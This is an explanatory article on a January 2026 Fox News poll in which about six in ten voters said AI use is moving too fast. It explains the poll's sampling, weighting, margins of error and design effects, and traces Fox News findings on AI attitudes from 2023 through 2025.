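# The 2026 Fox News Poll in Which Six in Ten Voters Said AI Is Moving Too Fast

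## How the Fox News Poll is conducted and what its margins of error mean

In a January 2026 Fox News Poll, about six in ten US registered voters said the use of artificial intelligence (AI) was moving too quickly, and 63% had little or no confidence that the federal government could regulate AI properly.

Fox News (2026) published the two results on February 2. They come from interviews with 1,005 registered voters between January 23 and 26. Their reliability depends on how the pollsters found those voters and how much a sample of that size can differ from the whole electorate.

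AI was a small part of a long questionnaire. In its topline, which gives each question's wording and whole-sample result, Fox News (2026) released questions 1 to 50 on January 28 and 29 and held the rest for later. Those questions covered Donald Trump's performance, the parties, the economy, immigration enforcement and military action abroad. If the numbering follows the order of the interview, voters were asked about AI only after all of those topics. Fox News cautions that question order and wording can influence results.

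### Who runs the poll

Beacon Research, which Fox News labels Democratic, and Shaw & Company Research, which it labels Republican, jointly direct the survey. Braun Research of Princeton, New Jersey, does the fieldwork.

Pairing firms from opposite parties helps guard against partisan slant, because each firm has a reason to object if a question or weighting choice favors the other side, and neither controls the survey alone. This matters more for Fox News than for most sponsors, because many readers expect the network's polls to lean Republican. *Democrats hit historic high in Fox News Poll as GOP loses ground* (2026), from the newsletter Strength In Numbers, notes that a bipartisan duo conducts the January survey "despite the network's reputation". The pairing doesn't guard against other kinds of error, since two firms that use the same sampling method are both subject to its weaknesses.

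According to an older method note from Fox News, the same pollsters have run the survey since February 2011, when they took over from Opinion Dynamics Corporation. Beacon Research was called Anderson Robbins Research until 2019.

### From the voter file to the published percentages

The pollsters start from a voter file, a list of registered voters with contact details. Fox News (2026) names the data company Aristotle as the supplier in its April 2026 methodology statement. The number of respondents from each state is proportional to the number of voters there, so a state with 8% of the country's registered voters should supply about 80 of 1,005 respondents.

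The pollsters then draw two random samples, one of voters with a cellphone number on record and one of voters with a landline number, and remove duplicates. They text a random part of the cellphone sample a link to an online version of the survey, and take anyone who completes it off the list of cellphones to call.

The January poll included 106 interviews on landlines, 645 on cellphones and 254 online. Live interviewers spoke to about 75% of the respondents, and the rest read the questions on a screen.

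Interviewers call an unanswered number six times on average, over a field period that typically lasts four days. They also confirm that each person is registered to vote. For the online version, each link works only once, and one question tests whether the respondent is paying attention. The pollsters also screen for people who finish unusually fast or give the same answer down a whole column.

Fox News also sets quotas by region and by sex, with a target of 53% women and 47% men. The quotas keep the sample in proportion but make it slightly less random, because a person's chance of being interviewed depends partly on who has already taken part.

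The last step is weighting, which counts some respondents more than others so that the sample matches the population. If a group makes up 20% of registered voters but only 16% of respondents, each respondent in that group counts as 20/16, or 1.25 people. Respondents in overrepresented groups count as less than one. Fox News generally weights by age, race, education and area. It takes its target shares from the voter file, the Census Bureau's American Community Survey and the Fox News Voter Analysis. Fox News (2024) describes the Voter Analysis as a survey of the electorate by NORC, a research organization at the University of Chicago, for Fox News and the Associated Press.

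Unlike most of its competitors, the Fox News Poll does not include party among its weights. *Polls missed bigger on the midterms than in 2016* (Rothschild, 2026) cites a Pew Research Center analysis in which nearly 70% of national polls in 2024 weighted on party affiliation or past vote. Leaving party out means that real changes in allegiance can show up in the results, but a sample with too many Democrats or Republicans goes uncorrected. The January sample shows no sign of such an imbalance. In that poll, 41% of respondents identified with or leaned toward the Democrats and 43% the Republicans. In the previous nine Fox News polls, going back to December 2024, each party's share stayed between 40% and 43%.

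### Who is missing

The Fox News Poll surveys registered voters, so it leaves out every adult who is not registered, including all noncitizens. Marquette Law School (2026) interviewed 1,076 adults in July 2026, of whom 886 were registered. Roughly one in six of those adults would have been outside the Fox News Poll's population. A survey of all adults may get different results from the January poll simply because it includes unregistered adults.

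The Fox News poll also misses registered voters whose records contain no phone number. Many academic and media polls avoid this problem by using a probability-based panel, a standing group of survey takers recruited by random sampling. The panel behind the Associated Press and NORC polls, for example, is recruited by mail, email, telephone and in-person visits from households sampled from a frame that covers about 97% of the US household population (AP-NORC, 2026).

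The larger problem for any poll is that most people who receive a call or a text from a pollster do not take part. A low response rate does not by itself make a result wrong. The damage depends on how different the people who answer are from those who do not:

error from non-response = (share who do not respond) × (result among respondents − result among non-respondents)

If 95% of the voters in a sample do not respond, and respondents are 4 points more likely than the others to think AI is moving too fast, the poll will overstate that view by 3.8 points. If the two groups hold the same views, non-response causes no error, even at that response rate. Interviewing more people of the same kind does not reduce the error. Weighting can reduce it, but only where the differences are linked to age, race, education or area. It cannot correct for attitudes, such as distrust of technology or of strangers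 on the phone, that differ between respondents and non-respondents of the same age and education.

Fox News gives no response rate in its methodology statement, and no census of opinions about AI exists to check the sample against, but elections provide an indirect test. In *The bad news — and good news — about how the polls did*, Morris (2026) looked for non-response bias, which had affected polls in 2016 and 2020, after the November 2026 midterms. People who said in Morris's own surveys that they would definitely vote had backed Kamala Harris over Trump in 2024 by 5.2 points, compared with about 5 points among those who actually voted in the midterms. Morris concludes that most high-quality samples in 2026 were politically representative. This is mildly reassuring about the January poll, but Morris weights by past vote and Fox News does not, and a sample with the right mix of partisans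 can still have unusual attitudes to technology.

### The margin of sampling error

Even if everyone answered, a sample would differ somewhat from the population by the luck of the draw. The margin of sampling error measures that luck. At the usual 95% confidence level, if pollsters drew many random samples and put the margin around each result, about 95% of those ranges would contain the true figure. For a simple random sample the formula is:

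margin = 1.96 × √( p(1 − p) / n )

Here p is the result as a proportion and n is the number of respondents. The margin is widest when p is 0.5, so pollsters normally use that value to calculate a single margin for the whole survey. With n = 1,005, the margin is 3.1 percentage points, which Fox News rounds to 3. Using the actual result of 60% instead gives 3.0.

Because the margin of error shrinks with the square root of the sample size, a pollster must interview four times as many people to halve it. Small groups therefore have wide margins, at 6.9 points for 200 respondents and 9.8 points for 100, the smallest group for which Fox News shows results. The ±3 points on the front of the poll does not apply to results by party, age or sex.

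Both headline results are clear majorities even after allowing for a margin of error of 3 points either way. The share who think AI is moving too quickly is between about 57% and 63%, and the share with little or no confidence in federal regulation is between about 60% and 66%.

### The design effect

The simple formula is too optimistic for a weighted poll. When some people count for more than others, the result depends more heavily on fewer answers, and it varies more from sample to sample. The design effect is the factor by which weighting and sample design increase the variance of a result. A common approximation for the part due to weighting is:

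design effect = n × (sum of the squared weights) / (sum of the weights)²

The design effect estimates how many times larger weighting makes the variance of a poll result. It equals 1 if every respondent has a weight of 1, and 1.25 if half have a weight of 1.5 and half have a weight of 0.5. Because the margin of error depends on the square root of the variance, the pollster multiplies the simple margin by the square root of the design effect.

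The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey from the same winter, reports a design effect of 1.68 for 1,330 US adults interviewed between February 17 and March 20. The simple formula gives a margin of 2.7 points for a sample that size. Multiplying that by the square root of 1.68, about 1.3, gives the 3.5 points that Annenberg reports. The 1,330 weighted interviews carry about as much information as 792 unweighted ones.

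The same factor would widen the Fox News margin from 3.1 points to 4.0:

| Respondents | Margin from the simple formula | Margin with a design effect of 1.68 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,005 | ±3.1 | ±4.0 |
| 500 | ±4.4 | ±5.7 |
| 200 | ±6.9 | ±9.0 |
| 100 | ±9.8 | ±12.7 |

Fox News does not publish the poll's design effect in the topline, the article on the AI results or the methodology statement. Its rounded margins of error suggest that it leaves the design effect out. The topline gives ±4 points for questions asked of half a sample. Half of a 1,000-person sample has a simple margin of 4.4 points, which rounds to 4, but a design effect of only 1.1 would raise that to 4.6, which rounds to 5.

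Fox News's true design effect may well be lower than Annenberg's, since Fox News describes its weights as minor. Other pollsters' margins suggest a plausible range. Marquette's ±3.2 points for 1,076 adults implies a design effect of about 1.15. AP-NORC (2026) polled 1,203 adults in the same month as the Fox News survey and reported ±3.9 points, which implies a design effect of about 1.9. Design effects in this range would put the Fox News margin between 3.3 and 4.3 points.

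This matters most when comparing polls. AP-NORC interviewed more people than Fox News but reported a wider margin of error. Most of the difference is probably due to what each organization includes in the figure, so Fox's narrower margin does not mean its poll is more precise. The headline results hold after the correction, since 60% with a margin of 4.3 points is still a majority.

### Comparing one poll with another

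A change between two polls has its own margin, which is larger than that of either poll because luck affects both samples. For two independent samples it is:

margin of the difference = 1.96 × √( p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂ )

For two polls of about 1,000 people with results near 50%, the margin of error for the change between them is 4.4 points, or 5.7 if both have a design effect of 1.68. Checking whether the two polls' ranges overlap can miss a real change, because ranges of ±3.1 points stop overlapping only when the results are more than 6 points apart, and a smaller change can already be too large to attribute to chance.

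Two other trends in the January topline illustrate the formula, assuming the earlier samples also had about 1,000 respondents. The share of voters who called Immigration and Customs Enforcement, the federal deportation agency, too aggressive rose from 49% in July 2025 to 59% in January 2026, a ten-point change that is well beyond either margin. Approval of Trump's performance rose from 41% in November 2025 to 44% in January, a three-point change that is within both margins and may be noise.

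The formula accounts only for chance variation in who is sampled. Fox News conducted its polls entirely by telephone before January 2024, whereas a quarter of respondents in 2026 answered online, so a difference between 2023 and 2026 results may partly reflect the change in method. People may answer differently when they read a question privately than when they speak to a stranger, and Fox News notes that the online wording sometimes differs slightly from the telephone wording. Because only a quarter of respondents answered online, an 8-point shift in their responses would move the overall result by about 2 points.

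Even polls from after the change differ in how many voters give no opinion. The share with no opinion on Trump's handling of the economy fell from 7% in April 2025 to less than half a percent in January 2026. When fewer voters are recorded as undecided, the combined share of the other answers must rise, even if nobody has changed their mind.

### The poll's election record

Pollster ratings test polls against election results. The best-known ratings come from Silver Bulletin, the newsletter of election analyst Nate Silver. Silver Bulletin's *So, how did the polls do in 2024?* (2025) explains that the newsletter takes each firm's polls from the last three weeks before an election, compares the lead they showed with the actual lead, and adjusts for how hard each race was to poll. The January 2026 update rated more than 500 pollsters, according to Marquette University's *Marquette Law School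 Poll again ranked No. 2* (2026), and Silver named The Washington Post, Marquette and the New York Times/Siena poll as the top pollsters.

Silver Bulletin uses the Fox News Poll in its averages, but the poll is easy to miss in these tables because it is listed under its pollsters, Beacon Research and Shaw & Company. The evidence that Fox News polls have not historically favored Republican candidates is second-hand. It comes from a reader's comment on Silver Bulletin's ratings page that paraphrased the site's 2024 forecast.

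In the January Fox News poll, Democrats led by 6 points in the vote for Congress, compared with 4.5 in the Strength In Numbers average of polls at the time. Disapproval of Trump exceeded approval by 12 points, compared with 18 in that average. The sample was therefore slightly more favorable than average to Democrats on one question and noticeably more favorable to Trump on the other, which doesn't suggest a consistent partisan tilt. Both differences are also within the range of chance, or close to it, because the margin of error on a lead is about twice the margin on a single percentage, or roughly 6 points here.

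Election polls miss by more than random sampling error would predict. Silver Bulletin puts their average error on the lead at 5.9 points since 1998, while sampling error alone would produce an average of about 2.5 points in a two-way race with 1,005 respondents. Some of the difference comes from smaller samples and from primaries, which are hard to poll, but much of it comes from problems that the margin of error doesn't cover. In 2023 and 2024 the average error fell to 4.5 points, the lowest in the database, but the polls that missed mostly understated support for Republicans.

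In November 2026 the polling error went the other way. Keeter (2026) reports in *A First Look at Polling Performance in 2026*, for the Pew Research Center, that polls generally got the direction of the midterms right but understated the Democrats' advantage. Morris puts the average miss at 3.5 points, compared with a typical 2.8 on the same measure since 1998, and attributes most of it to likely-voter models, which pollsters use to estimate who will vote. The January results on AI cover all registered voters, so errors in likely-voter models cannot have affected them.

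In *The 2026 Midterms Will Be Uniquely Difficult for Polls*, Dimock (2026) argues that polls have not gotten worse but must now deal with fake respondents and with synthetic surveys, in which AI stands in for people. The Fox News Poll has some protection that online surveys open to anyone lack, because its pollsters choose whom to contact from a list of real voters and speak to three-quarters of the respondents by phone.

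## What Fox News polls found about AI from 2023 to 2025

Fox News asked voters about AI in five national polls between April 2023 and December 2025. The first came less than five months after OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT. The pollsters rarely repeated a whole set of questions, so only some results form a trend. The table shows the questions they asked more than once. A dash means Fox News reported no result.

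| | Apr 21–24, 2023 | May 19–22, 2023 | June 13–16, 2025 | Nov 14–17, 2025 | Dec 12–15, 2025 | Comparable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Registered voters interviewed | 1,004 | 1,001 | 1,003 | 1,005 | 1,001 | |
| Of whom online | 0 | 0 | 288 | 255 | 255 | |
| AI is good for society | 38% | – | 43% | 37% | – | April 2023 and June 2025 only |
| Confident in federal regulation | 39% | – | 38% | – | – | Probably |
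| First reaction is negative | – | 35% | 43% | – | – | Roughly |
| Extremely or very concerned | – | 56% | – | – | 63% | Yes |
| Use AI at least monthly | – | – | 42% | – | 48% | Yes |

### April 2023: regulation and familiarity

Fox News (2023) reported that 76% of voters in April 2023 considered federal regulation of AI important. Only 39% had a great deal or some confidence in the government's ability to regulate it properly, while 59% had not much or none. Republicans were more doubtful than Democrats at the time.

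Daron Shaw, the Republican on the polling team, thought the low confidence "probably says something about opinion on the tech and opinion on our leaders". The confidence question doesn't separate these two opinions. A voter who thinks AI is too complicated to regulate gives the same answer as one who thinks regulation is feasible but distrusts the people in office.

More voters called AI bad for society (46%) than good (38%), and just over one in ten said it depends (Fox News, 2023). The article attributes these figures to voters familiar with AI, but they describe the whole sample.

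Voters who knew the technology liked it better. About half said they were at least somewhat familiar with AI or programs such as ChatGPT. In that half, 46% called AI good for society (Fox News, 2023) and about 40% called it bad. Given the overall result, roughly 30% of the unfamiliar half must have called AI good and 52% bad.

Voters familiar with AI also had more confidence in the government than unfamiliar voters did (46% to 33%). Among familiar voters, 78% thought regulation was important, compared with 73% of unfamiliar voters. That five-point gap could be chance, because the margin of error for the difference between two groups of about 500 is 5.3 points at these percentages.

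Younger voters, men and college graduates were more likely to be familiar with AI. Some 65% of voters under 45 were familiar with it, compared with 41% of older voters. The figures were 60% for men and 42% for women, and 57% for college graduates and 46% for other voters. Men and younger voters were also among the groups most favorable to AI when Fox News polled again in 2025, so part of the gap in favorability between familiar and unfamiliar voters probably reflects who tried AI early. If familiarity itself makes people favorable, approval should have grown as use spread, and the later polls allow a rough test of that.

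### May 2023: first reactions

A month later the pollsters asked voters for their main reaction to AI without offering a list of answers. Fox News (2023) reported that the most common reply, from 16%, was that AI is frightening or dangerous. Another 11% called it a bad idea in general and 8% said they could not trust it, bringing the negative replies to 35%. Positive replies totaled 18%, with 7% finding AI innovative, 6% impressed or excited and 5% cautiously optimistic.

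Nearly half of the sample had a reaction that was neither. Some said AI confused them (7%), thought of robots (6%), had mixed feelings (6%) or wanted more research (4%).

Shaw said the speed of AI's development was weighing on people's minds. This was Shaw's interpretation, as none of the groups of replies that Fox News published was about speed.

Open questions show what comes to mind first, which can be quite different from what people believe when asked about a specific subject. Only 4% of voters mentioned a threat to jobs when Fox News asked an open question about AI in May 2023, and 3% did in June 2025. When Fox News asked directly about jobs in November 2025, 58% expected AI to eliminate more than it created.

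Only a quarter of voters had used AI in 2023, including 44% of those under 35 and 9% of those over 65. Voters over 65 were among the most worried about it, and those under 35 were among the least. Overall, 56% were concerned about AI, which tied it with climate change for 11th place on a list of 15 worries.

Most voters (86%) thought AI would change life in the United States in the next few years, either a lot (43%) or some (43%). When the pollsters repeated the question in late February and early March 2026, Fox News (2026) reported a nearly identical total of 87%, but the share expecting a lot of change had risen to 53%. That ten-point rise is more than twice the margin of error for a change between two polls of this size.

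### June 2025: fewer voters in the middle

When Fox News conducted its June 2025 poll, Congress was debating whether to block enforcement of state AI laws. In May, the House of Representatives had passed a budget bill that included a ten-year moratorium on enforcing them. Supporters didn't want companies to have to follow different rules in every state. Opponents objected that Congress had passed no general AI law to replace the state laws. On July 1, two weeks after Fox News finished its interviews, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium.

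The public seems to have agreed with the Senate. The Institute for Family Studies' *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) cites polls in which Americans opposed the moratorium by three to one, and opposed by the same margin a later attempt to override state AI laws through the annual defense bill. Fox News reported no question on the moratorium. Its June questions were mostly about general attitudes, so they are more useful for comparison with 2023 than for understanding the vote.

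In June, 43% of voters thought AI was good for society and 47% thought it was bad. Fox News (2025) noted that the favorable share had risen five points since April 2023, while the unfavorable share had barely changed from 46%. The margin of error for that change is 4.3 points by the simple formula, so the rise is just outside it. A design effect of 1.4 or more, well inside the range that other pollsters' margins imply, would put the rise within the margin of error.

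Most of the apparent increase may also have come from a drop in the share of voters who chose neither good nor bad, from 16% in April 2023 to 10% in June 2025. Among voters who took a side, the favorable share went from 45% to 48%, a change well within the margin of error. Some people who would once have said "it depends" may have chosen good instead, or interviewers may have recorded fewer such answers.

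First reactions to AI changed in a similar way. Positive and negative reactions each rose eight points, to 26% and 43% respectively, while other answers fell from 47% to 31%. Confusion dropped from 7% to 2%, and hardly anyone still thought of robots or science fiction. Shaw saw "a slight increase in comfort and positivity", which is true of one part of the sample, but discomfort grew just as much.

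The kinds of negative reactions had also changed. Distrust had nearly doubled, from 8% to 15%, while fear was about as common as before, at 15%. This comparison is only approximate, because the category labels differed slightly between 2023 and 2025, and sorting free answers into categories takes judgment. A reply such as "I don't like where this is going" could count as fear or as general negativity, depending on who sorts it.

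Voters' confidence in the government to regulate AI properly hardly changed. In June 2025, 38% were confident, compared with 39% in 2023, and the share without confidence went from 59% to 62%. Both changes are within the margin of error. In February 2026, Fox News called the lack of confidence largely consistent since 2023. The stable totals could still hide shifts within the parties. Joe Biden was president in April 2023 and Trump in June 2025, and by then Republicans were more confident than Democrats.

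The question's position in the survey may also have affected the answers. When Fox News (2025) released most of the June topline, it held back questions 55 to 59, which were probably the five AI questions whose results it reported later. If so, voters had just answered a series of questions about Biden's decline in office, in which 68% said the previous administration had not been honest about the president's mental fitness. Those questions were hardly a neutral lead-in to one about trust in the government, although it is impossible to say how much they affected the answers.

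Voters were more confident in their own ability to tell whether AI or a human had created something they read, saw or heard, with 60% confident and 39% not. The confident share was still 60% in early 2026. These figures measure only confidence, because the pollsters did not test voters with real and artificial examples.

As in 2023, people who used AI thought better of it. Of those who called AI good for society, 47% used it daily or weekly, while 77% of those who called it bad used it rarely or never. Using AI may improve people's opinion of it, or people who dislike it may be less likely to try it. The groups most likely to call AI good were urban voters (60%), nonwhite voters (56%) and voters under 45 (53%), while 55% of rural voters called it bad. Republicans and Democrats differed less than urban and rural voters did, with 47% of Republicans and 44% of Democrats calling AI good, compared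 with 34% of independents.

### November 2025: the fall from 43% to 37%

In November the pollsters asked whether AI was good or bad for five things. Balara (2025), in *How do voters feel about AI?*, reported that half of voters called it good for their day-to-day life, but only 37% called it good for their mental health and 37% for society in general. Only employed voters were asked the other two questions. They called AI good for their current job by 51% to 39%, but bad for their long-term career by 48% to 43%.

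Balara does not compare the 37% for society with June's 43%, and readers should be careful about doing so. Together, the two figures appear to show a six-point fall in five months that erased the whole gain since 2023.

In June the question about society seems to have been asked on its own. In November it was one of a set in which the other items were personal, and voters may have split an opinion they would otherwise have given as a single answer. For example, someone who finds AI handy for planning meals but worries about fake videos might, if asked only about society, say AI is good for it, with the meal plans in mind. Given the full set, the same person could call AI good for daily life and bad for society without having changed their mind.

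The list could instead have made voters view AI in general more favorably by reminding them of useful everyday applications. Pollsters can measure such effects by asking each version of a question to a random half of one sample. Fox News reported no such test.

Chance is a less likely explanation, because the six-point fall is larger than the margin of error for a change between these two polls. That margin is 4.3 points by the simple formula, and 5.5 with the design effect that Annenberg reported for its own survey. The political makeup of the sample hardly changed, so it does not explain the fall.

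The remaining explanations are the new format, a real change in opinion, or both. Figures from another pollster point to at least some real change. In Napolitan News Service's *Voters Split on What AI Means for America* (2025), 41% of voters thought AI was at least somewhat good for America in December 2025, down seven points from July. The share who thought it was bad rose 12 points over the same months, to 40%.

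Napolitan's favorable figure rose from 35% in June 2023 to 48%, then fell to 41%. The Fox News figure rose from 38% to 43%, then fell to 37%. Both peaked in the middle of 2025, but only Napolitan's ended above its 2023 level. An extra dip in the Fox figure caused by the list of five items would produce that difference, but so might other differences between the two pollsters. Opinion of AI probably worsened in the second half of 2025, but Fox's six-point drop is not a reliable measure of how much.

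The November results on jobs were more one-sided. Fifty-eight percent of voters expected AI to eliminate more jobs than it created over the next five years, 10% expected the reverse, and 31% thought it was too soon to say. Nearly every demographic group shared the majority view.

Balara reported that only three in ten employed voters were extremely or very concerned about losing their own job to AI, with 12% extremely concerned and 29% not at all concerned. The breakdown by occupation lists workers in sales, real estate and finance among the most concerned, at 24%, but that is lower than the figure for all employed voters. Either one of the figures is wrong or they describe different groups, so the occupational differences deserve little weight.

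On every item, voters with a college degree were at least ten points more likely than those without one to call AI good. The gap was 15 points on the item about their current job.

### December 2025: careful development and a divided vote on who should regulate

On December 11, 2025, Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws. He directed the attorney general to create a task force to challenge such laws in court, and the Commerce Department to identify the ones it considered too burdensome. States that kept those laws risked losing some federal broadband money. A president cannot repeal a state law by order, so the laws remained in force unless a court or Congress overturned them.

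Fox News began its interviews the next day. The topline from Fox News (2025) gives the exact wording. One question asked what should be the "top priority for U.S. policy on artificial intelligence development" and offered two answers:

- "Rapid advancement to maintain a global lead ahead of China and other nations", which 19% chose
- "Careful development to address potential risks and effects within the United States", which 80% chose

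An 80% majority is rare in American polling, and some of it comes from how the choice was set up, since few people oppose being careful. The answers also combined several ideas. A voter might want rapid development for the sake of medicine and have no interest in China, or might worry about risks abroad as well as at home. Voters who thought the country could be careful and stay ahead had no middle option. Even so, the pollsters mentioned the rivalry with China, the best-known argument for moving fast, and four in five voters still put something else first.

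Neither answer mentions slowing down, but *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) describes the groups most in favor of careful development as supporting "a slower pace". Women, Democrats, liberals and voters under 30 were more likely than average to choose careful development, though a majority of every group chose it. Careful development may well be slower in practice, but Fox News did not ask about pace directly until January.

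The pollsters also asked whom voters "trust most to regulate the development and use of artificial intelligence":

| Answer | Share of voters |
|---|---|
| The tech industry | 28% |
| State governments | 26% |
| Congress | 24% |
| The president | 11% |
| It should not be regulated | 11% |

The tech industry came first, but its four-point lead over Congress is within the margin of error, which is about 4.5 points for the gap between two answers to the same question. Supporters of public regulation also had to choose among the states, Congress and the president. Together those three options drew 61%, so most voters trusted some part of government more than they trusted the industry to regulate itself.

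For the executive order, the more relevant comparison is between the states and the president, whom voters preferred by 26% to 11%. This doesn't show whether voters supported the order, because Fox News did not mention it in the question and many respondents had probably not heard of it, as it was only a few days old. Some of the 24% who chose Congress may also have wanted a single national law to replace the state ones, as the order's supporters did.

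The 2023 question asked only about federal regulation, which 76% of voters called important. In 2025, voters who wanted companies to police themselves also counted as favoring regulation, so the fact that only 11% opposed it doesn't show that support had grown since 2023.

Forty-four percent of voters thought AI would do more to increase income inequality over the next five years, 20% thought it would do more to decrease it, and 35% thought it would make little difference. Voters earning at least $50,000 were more likely to expect inequality to grow (49%) than those earning less (37%). More than four in ten Democrats, Republicans and independents expected it to grow, an unusual level of agreement across parties for a question about inequality.

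### Use and concern grew together

The pollsters asked "How often do you use artificial intelligence technology, like ChatGPT?" in both June and December 2025, with the same five answers. The share using AI at least a few times a month rose from 42% to 48%, and the share who never used it fell from 38% to 27%. Both changes exceed the margin of error. Among monthly users in December, the most common purposes were research and learning (24%), asking questions (15%) and work (12%). Of everyone who used AI, 42% said "please" and "thank you" to it.

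The May 2023 poll asked whether people had used AI, while the later question asked how often they used it. The change in wording is unlikely to explain why the share of non-users fell from 74% to 27%, so it is safe to say that use spread.

The other repeated question, about concern, provides the best evidence of a change in attitudes since 2023. In both May 2023 and December 2025, voters said how concerned they were about "artificial intelligence technology" as one item in a list, whose order the pollsters randomized. The share who were extremely or very concerned rose from 56% to 63%. The pollsters asked only half the 2023 sample about AI, so the margin of error for the change is 5.3 points, or 6.8 with Annenberg's design effect. The seven-point rise is slightly larger than either margin.

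The switch to part-online interviewing could have raised the figure, but it seems to explain at most two or three of the seven points. If the new method had made people sound more worried in general, concern about other issues should have risen about as much as concern about AI. Between the same two polls, concern about inflation stayed at 90%, concern about political divisions rose from 79% to 82%, and concern about climate change rose from 56% to 58%.

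All of the increase came from people who were extremely concerned, whose share rose from 25% to 32%. The share who were very concerned stayed at 31%. The share who were "not very" concerned fell, while the share who were not at all concerned rose slightly, from 8% to 10%. Another Fox News poll in March 2026 put total concern at 66%, according to Fox News (2026), which suggests the December result was not a fluke.

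In December, AI ranked only eighth among ten voter concerns, well behind inflation and the price of healthcare (86%) but ahead of climate change and illegal immigration (57%). Its rank doesn't show whether it had become more important to voters since 2023, because the 2023 list was longer and partly different.

Balara reports that concern grew most among liberals and voters under 30, by 13 points in each group, and by 10 points among Democrats. The figure for young voters is uncertain because each poll included only 100 of them, so the margin of error for a change would be about 14 points. Still, it fits poorly with the hope that people become more comfortable with AI as they use it. Voters under 30 were three times as likely as those over 65 to use AI every month, and if anything their concern grew faster than other voters'.

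## What voters said in January 2026

Fox News published the answers to three AI questions from its January poll. The pollsters asked voters whether the use of AI in the United States was moving too quickly, too slowly or at about the right pace. They also asked how much confidence voters had in the federal government's ability to regulate AI properly, a question they had used in 2023 and 2025. Finally, they asked whether AI had helped voters personally, harmed them or not made much difference.

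| Question | Answer | Share of voters |
|---|---|---|
| Pace of AI use | Too quickly | 59% |
| | About the right pace | 33% |
| | Too slowly | 6% |
| Confidence in federal regulation | A great deal | 8% |
| | Some | 28% |
| | Not much or none at all | 63% |
| Effect on their own lives | Helped | 26% |
| | Not much difference | 53% |
| | Harmed | 20% |

The exact figures on pace and confidence appear in *Americans want AI for work, but oppose data centers near home*, an issue of FiftyPlusOne's weekly polling newsletter. Fox News reported the figures on personal effects.

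### The pace of AI use

Fifty-nine percent of voters said AI is moving "too quickly", which headlines rounded to "six in ten". That is still a majority after allowing for the margin of error. About ten voters said "too quickly" for every one who said "too slowly", so voters were mainly split between the 59% and the third who thought the pace was about right.

Only about 2% of voters had no opinion, which is low for a subject many people know little about. The format of the questions may explain this. In most of the topline, "don't know" is in parentheses, apparently because interviewers accept that answer but don't offer it. On a question in the same poll about abolishing Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), Fox News (2026) invited voters to say they didn't know enough, and 22% did. A similar invitation on AI would probably have lowered all three figures, including the 59%.

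The pace question was about the use of AI, according to Fox News and *To AI or Not To AI?* (Bevan, 2026), a RealClearPolling article that quotes parts of the wording. However, Fox News's list of polls summarizes the result as 60% thinking that AI is "advancing too quickly". Use is the spread of AI through offices, schools and public services, while "advancing" suggests that the technology itself is becoming more capable. Someone might want AI to get better at diagnosing cancer and still think that schools have adopted chatbots too hastily. Many respondents probably didn't draw this distinction, but the result is weaker evidence of what voters think about developing more powerful systems than the summary implies.

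Favoring careful AI development is also different from thinking AI use is moving too quickly. In December, Fox News (2025) found that 80% of voters favored careful development over rapid advancement. Six weeks later, 59% said AI use was moving too quickly. Unless opinion changed in between, at least 21% of voters favored careful development but did not think AI use was moving too quickly. In December, 19% chose rapid advancement to stay ahead of China and other nations, but in January only 6% said AI use was moving too slowly. By the same reasoning, at least 13% of voters wanted rapid advancement but did not think the current pace of use was too slow.

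Fox News reported that "too quickly" was a more common answer among women than men, white voters than nonwhite voters, people aged 65 and over than people under 30, and Democrats than Republicans. Its article gives no percentages for these groups. The sample had roughly 530 women and 470 men, so a difference between the sexes must exceed 6 points to fall outside the simple margin of error. The threshold would be 11 points for a comparison of 100 voters under 30 with 250 aged 65 and over.

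The differences by sex and race fit an earlier result, so they are less likely to be due to chance. In June 2025, Fox News (2025) found that 55% of women and 51% of white voters considered AI bad for society, while 52% of men and 56% of nonwhite voters considered it good.

### Effects on voters' own lives

A slim majority said AI had not made much difference in their lives. Among the rest, those who felt helped outnumbered those who felt harmed by six points. Chance alone would not readily produce that lead, which exceeds the margin of error for the gap between the two answers. That margin is 4.2 points by the simple formula and 5.8 points with a design effect of 1.9, the highest that other pollsters' margins imply.

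Earlier in the interview, the same voters answered a similar question about the Trump administration's economic policies. Fox News reported that 43% said the policies had hurt them, 20% said they had helped and 37% saw no difference. Voters were about half as likely to report harm from AI. Part of that gap may be political, because people who dislike a president have a reason to say the president's policies hurt them.

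Fox News named the groups most likely to say AI had helped or harmed them. A dash means the article gives no figure.

| Group | Helped | Harmed |
|---|---|---|
| All voters | 26% | 20% |
| Voters under 30 | 45% | 28% |
| Fathers | 46% | – |
| Men under 45 | 43% | – |
| Nonwhite women | – | 33% |
| Mothers | – | 29% |

Voters under 30 were more likely than average to give either answer. Only about a quarter of them saw no difference, compared with half of all voters. They were also less likely than voters over 65 to say that AI use was moving too quickly, even though more than one in four felt harmed by it.

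The article doesn't report how many mothers felt helped by AI, so the figures for parents don't show whether fathers like what AI has done for them and mothers don't. Voters under 30 reported harm at nearly the same rate as mothers, yet the share of them who felt helped was 17 points higher than the share who felt harmed.

Some of these figures are also less certain than they look. If the poll included only about 100 mothers, their margin of error would be about 9 points, and their true figure could be close to the average for all voters. The groups at the top of a long list of results are also probably there partly by chance. Fathers are 20 points above average on "helped", which is too large a gap to be chance alone, but another poll might well show a smaller one.

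Most voters who said AI use is moving too quickly did not say that AI had harmed them. Even if all of the 20% of voters who felt harmed also said "too quickly", at least 39% of all voters gave that answer without reporting harm. That is about two-thirds of the 59% who said "too quickly".

Those voters may be thinking of other people, or of the future. Answers about jobs in the November 2025 poll had a similar pattern. Most voters expected AI to eliminate more jobs than it created, but only a minority of employed voters were very worried about their own.

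### Confidence in federal regulation

Few voters had strong confidence in the government's ability to regulate AI. While 36% had at least "some" confidence, only 8% had "a great deal".

Fox News named three groups in which more than half were confident: supporters of Trump's MAGA movement (57%), Republican men (55%) and voters who described themselves as very conservative (52%). If each group had about 200 respondents, its margin of error would be about 7 points, so the true share in the last two groups could be below half.

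The low confidence may reflect voters' views of the federal government more than their views of AI. In the same poll, according to Fox News, 44% of voters approved of Trump's performance and 28% approved of Congress's. Trump's approval was 37% on healthcare and 35% on inflation. Approving of a politician's work is different from having confidence in a government's ability, so the comparison is loose. Still, the 36% figure is in line with these ratings, and many of the voters who lacked confidence might have said much the same about the government's ability to regulate banks or drugs.

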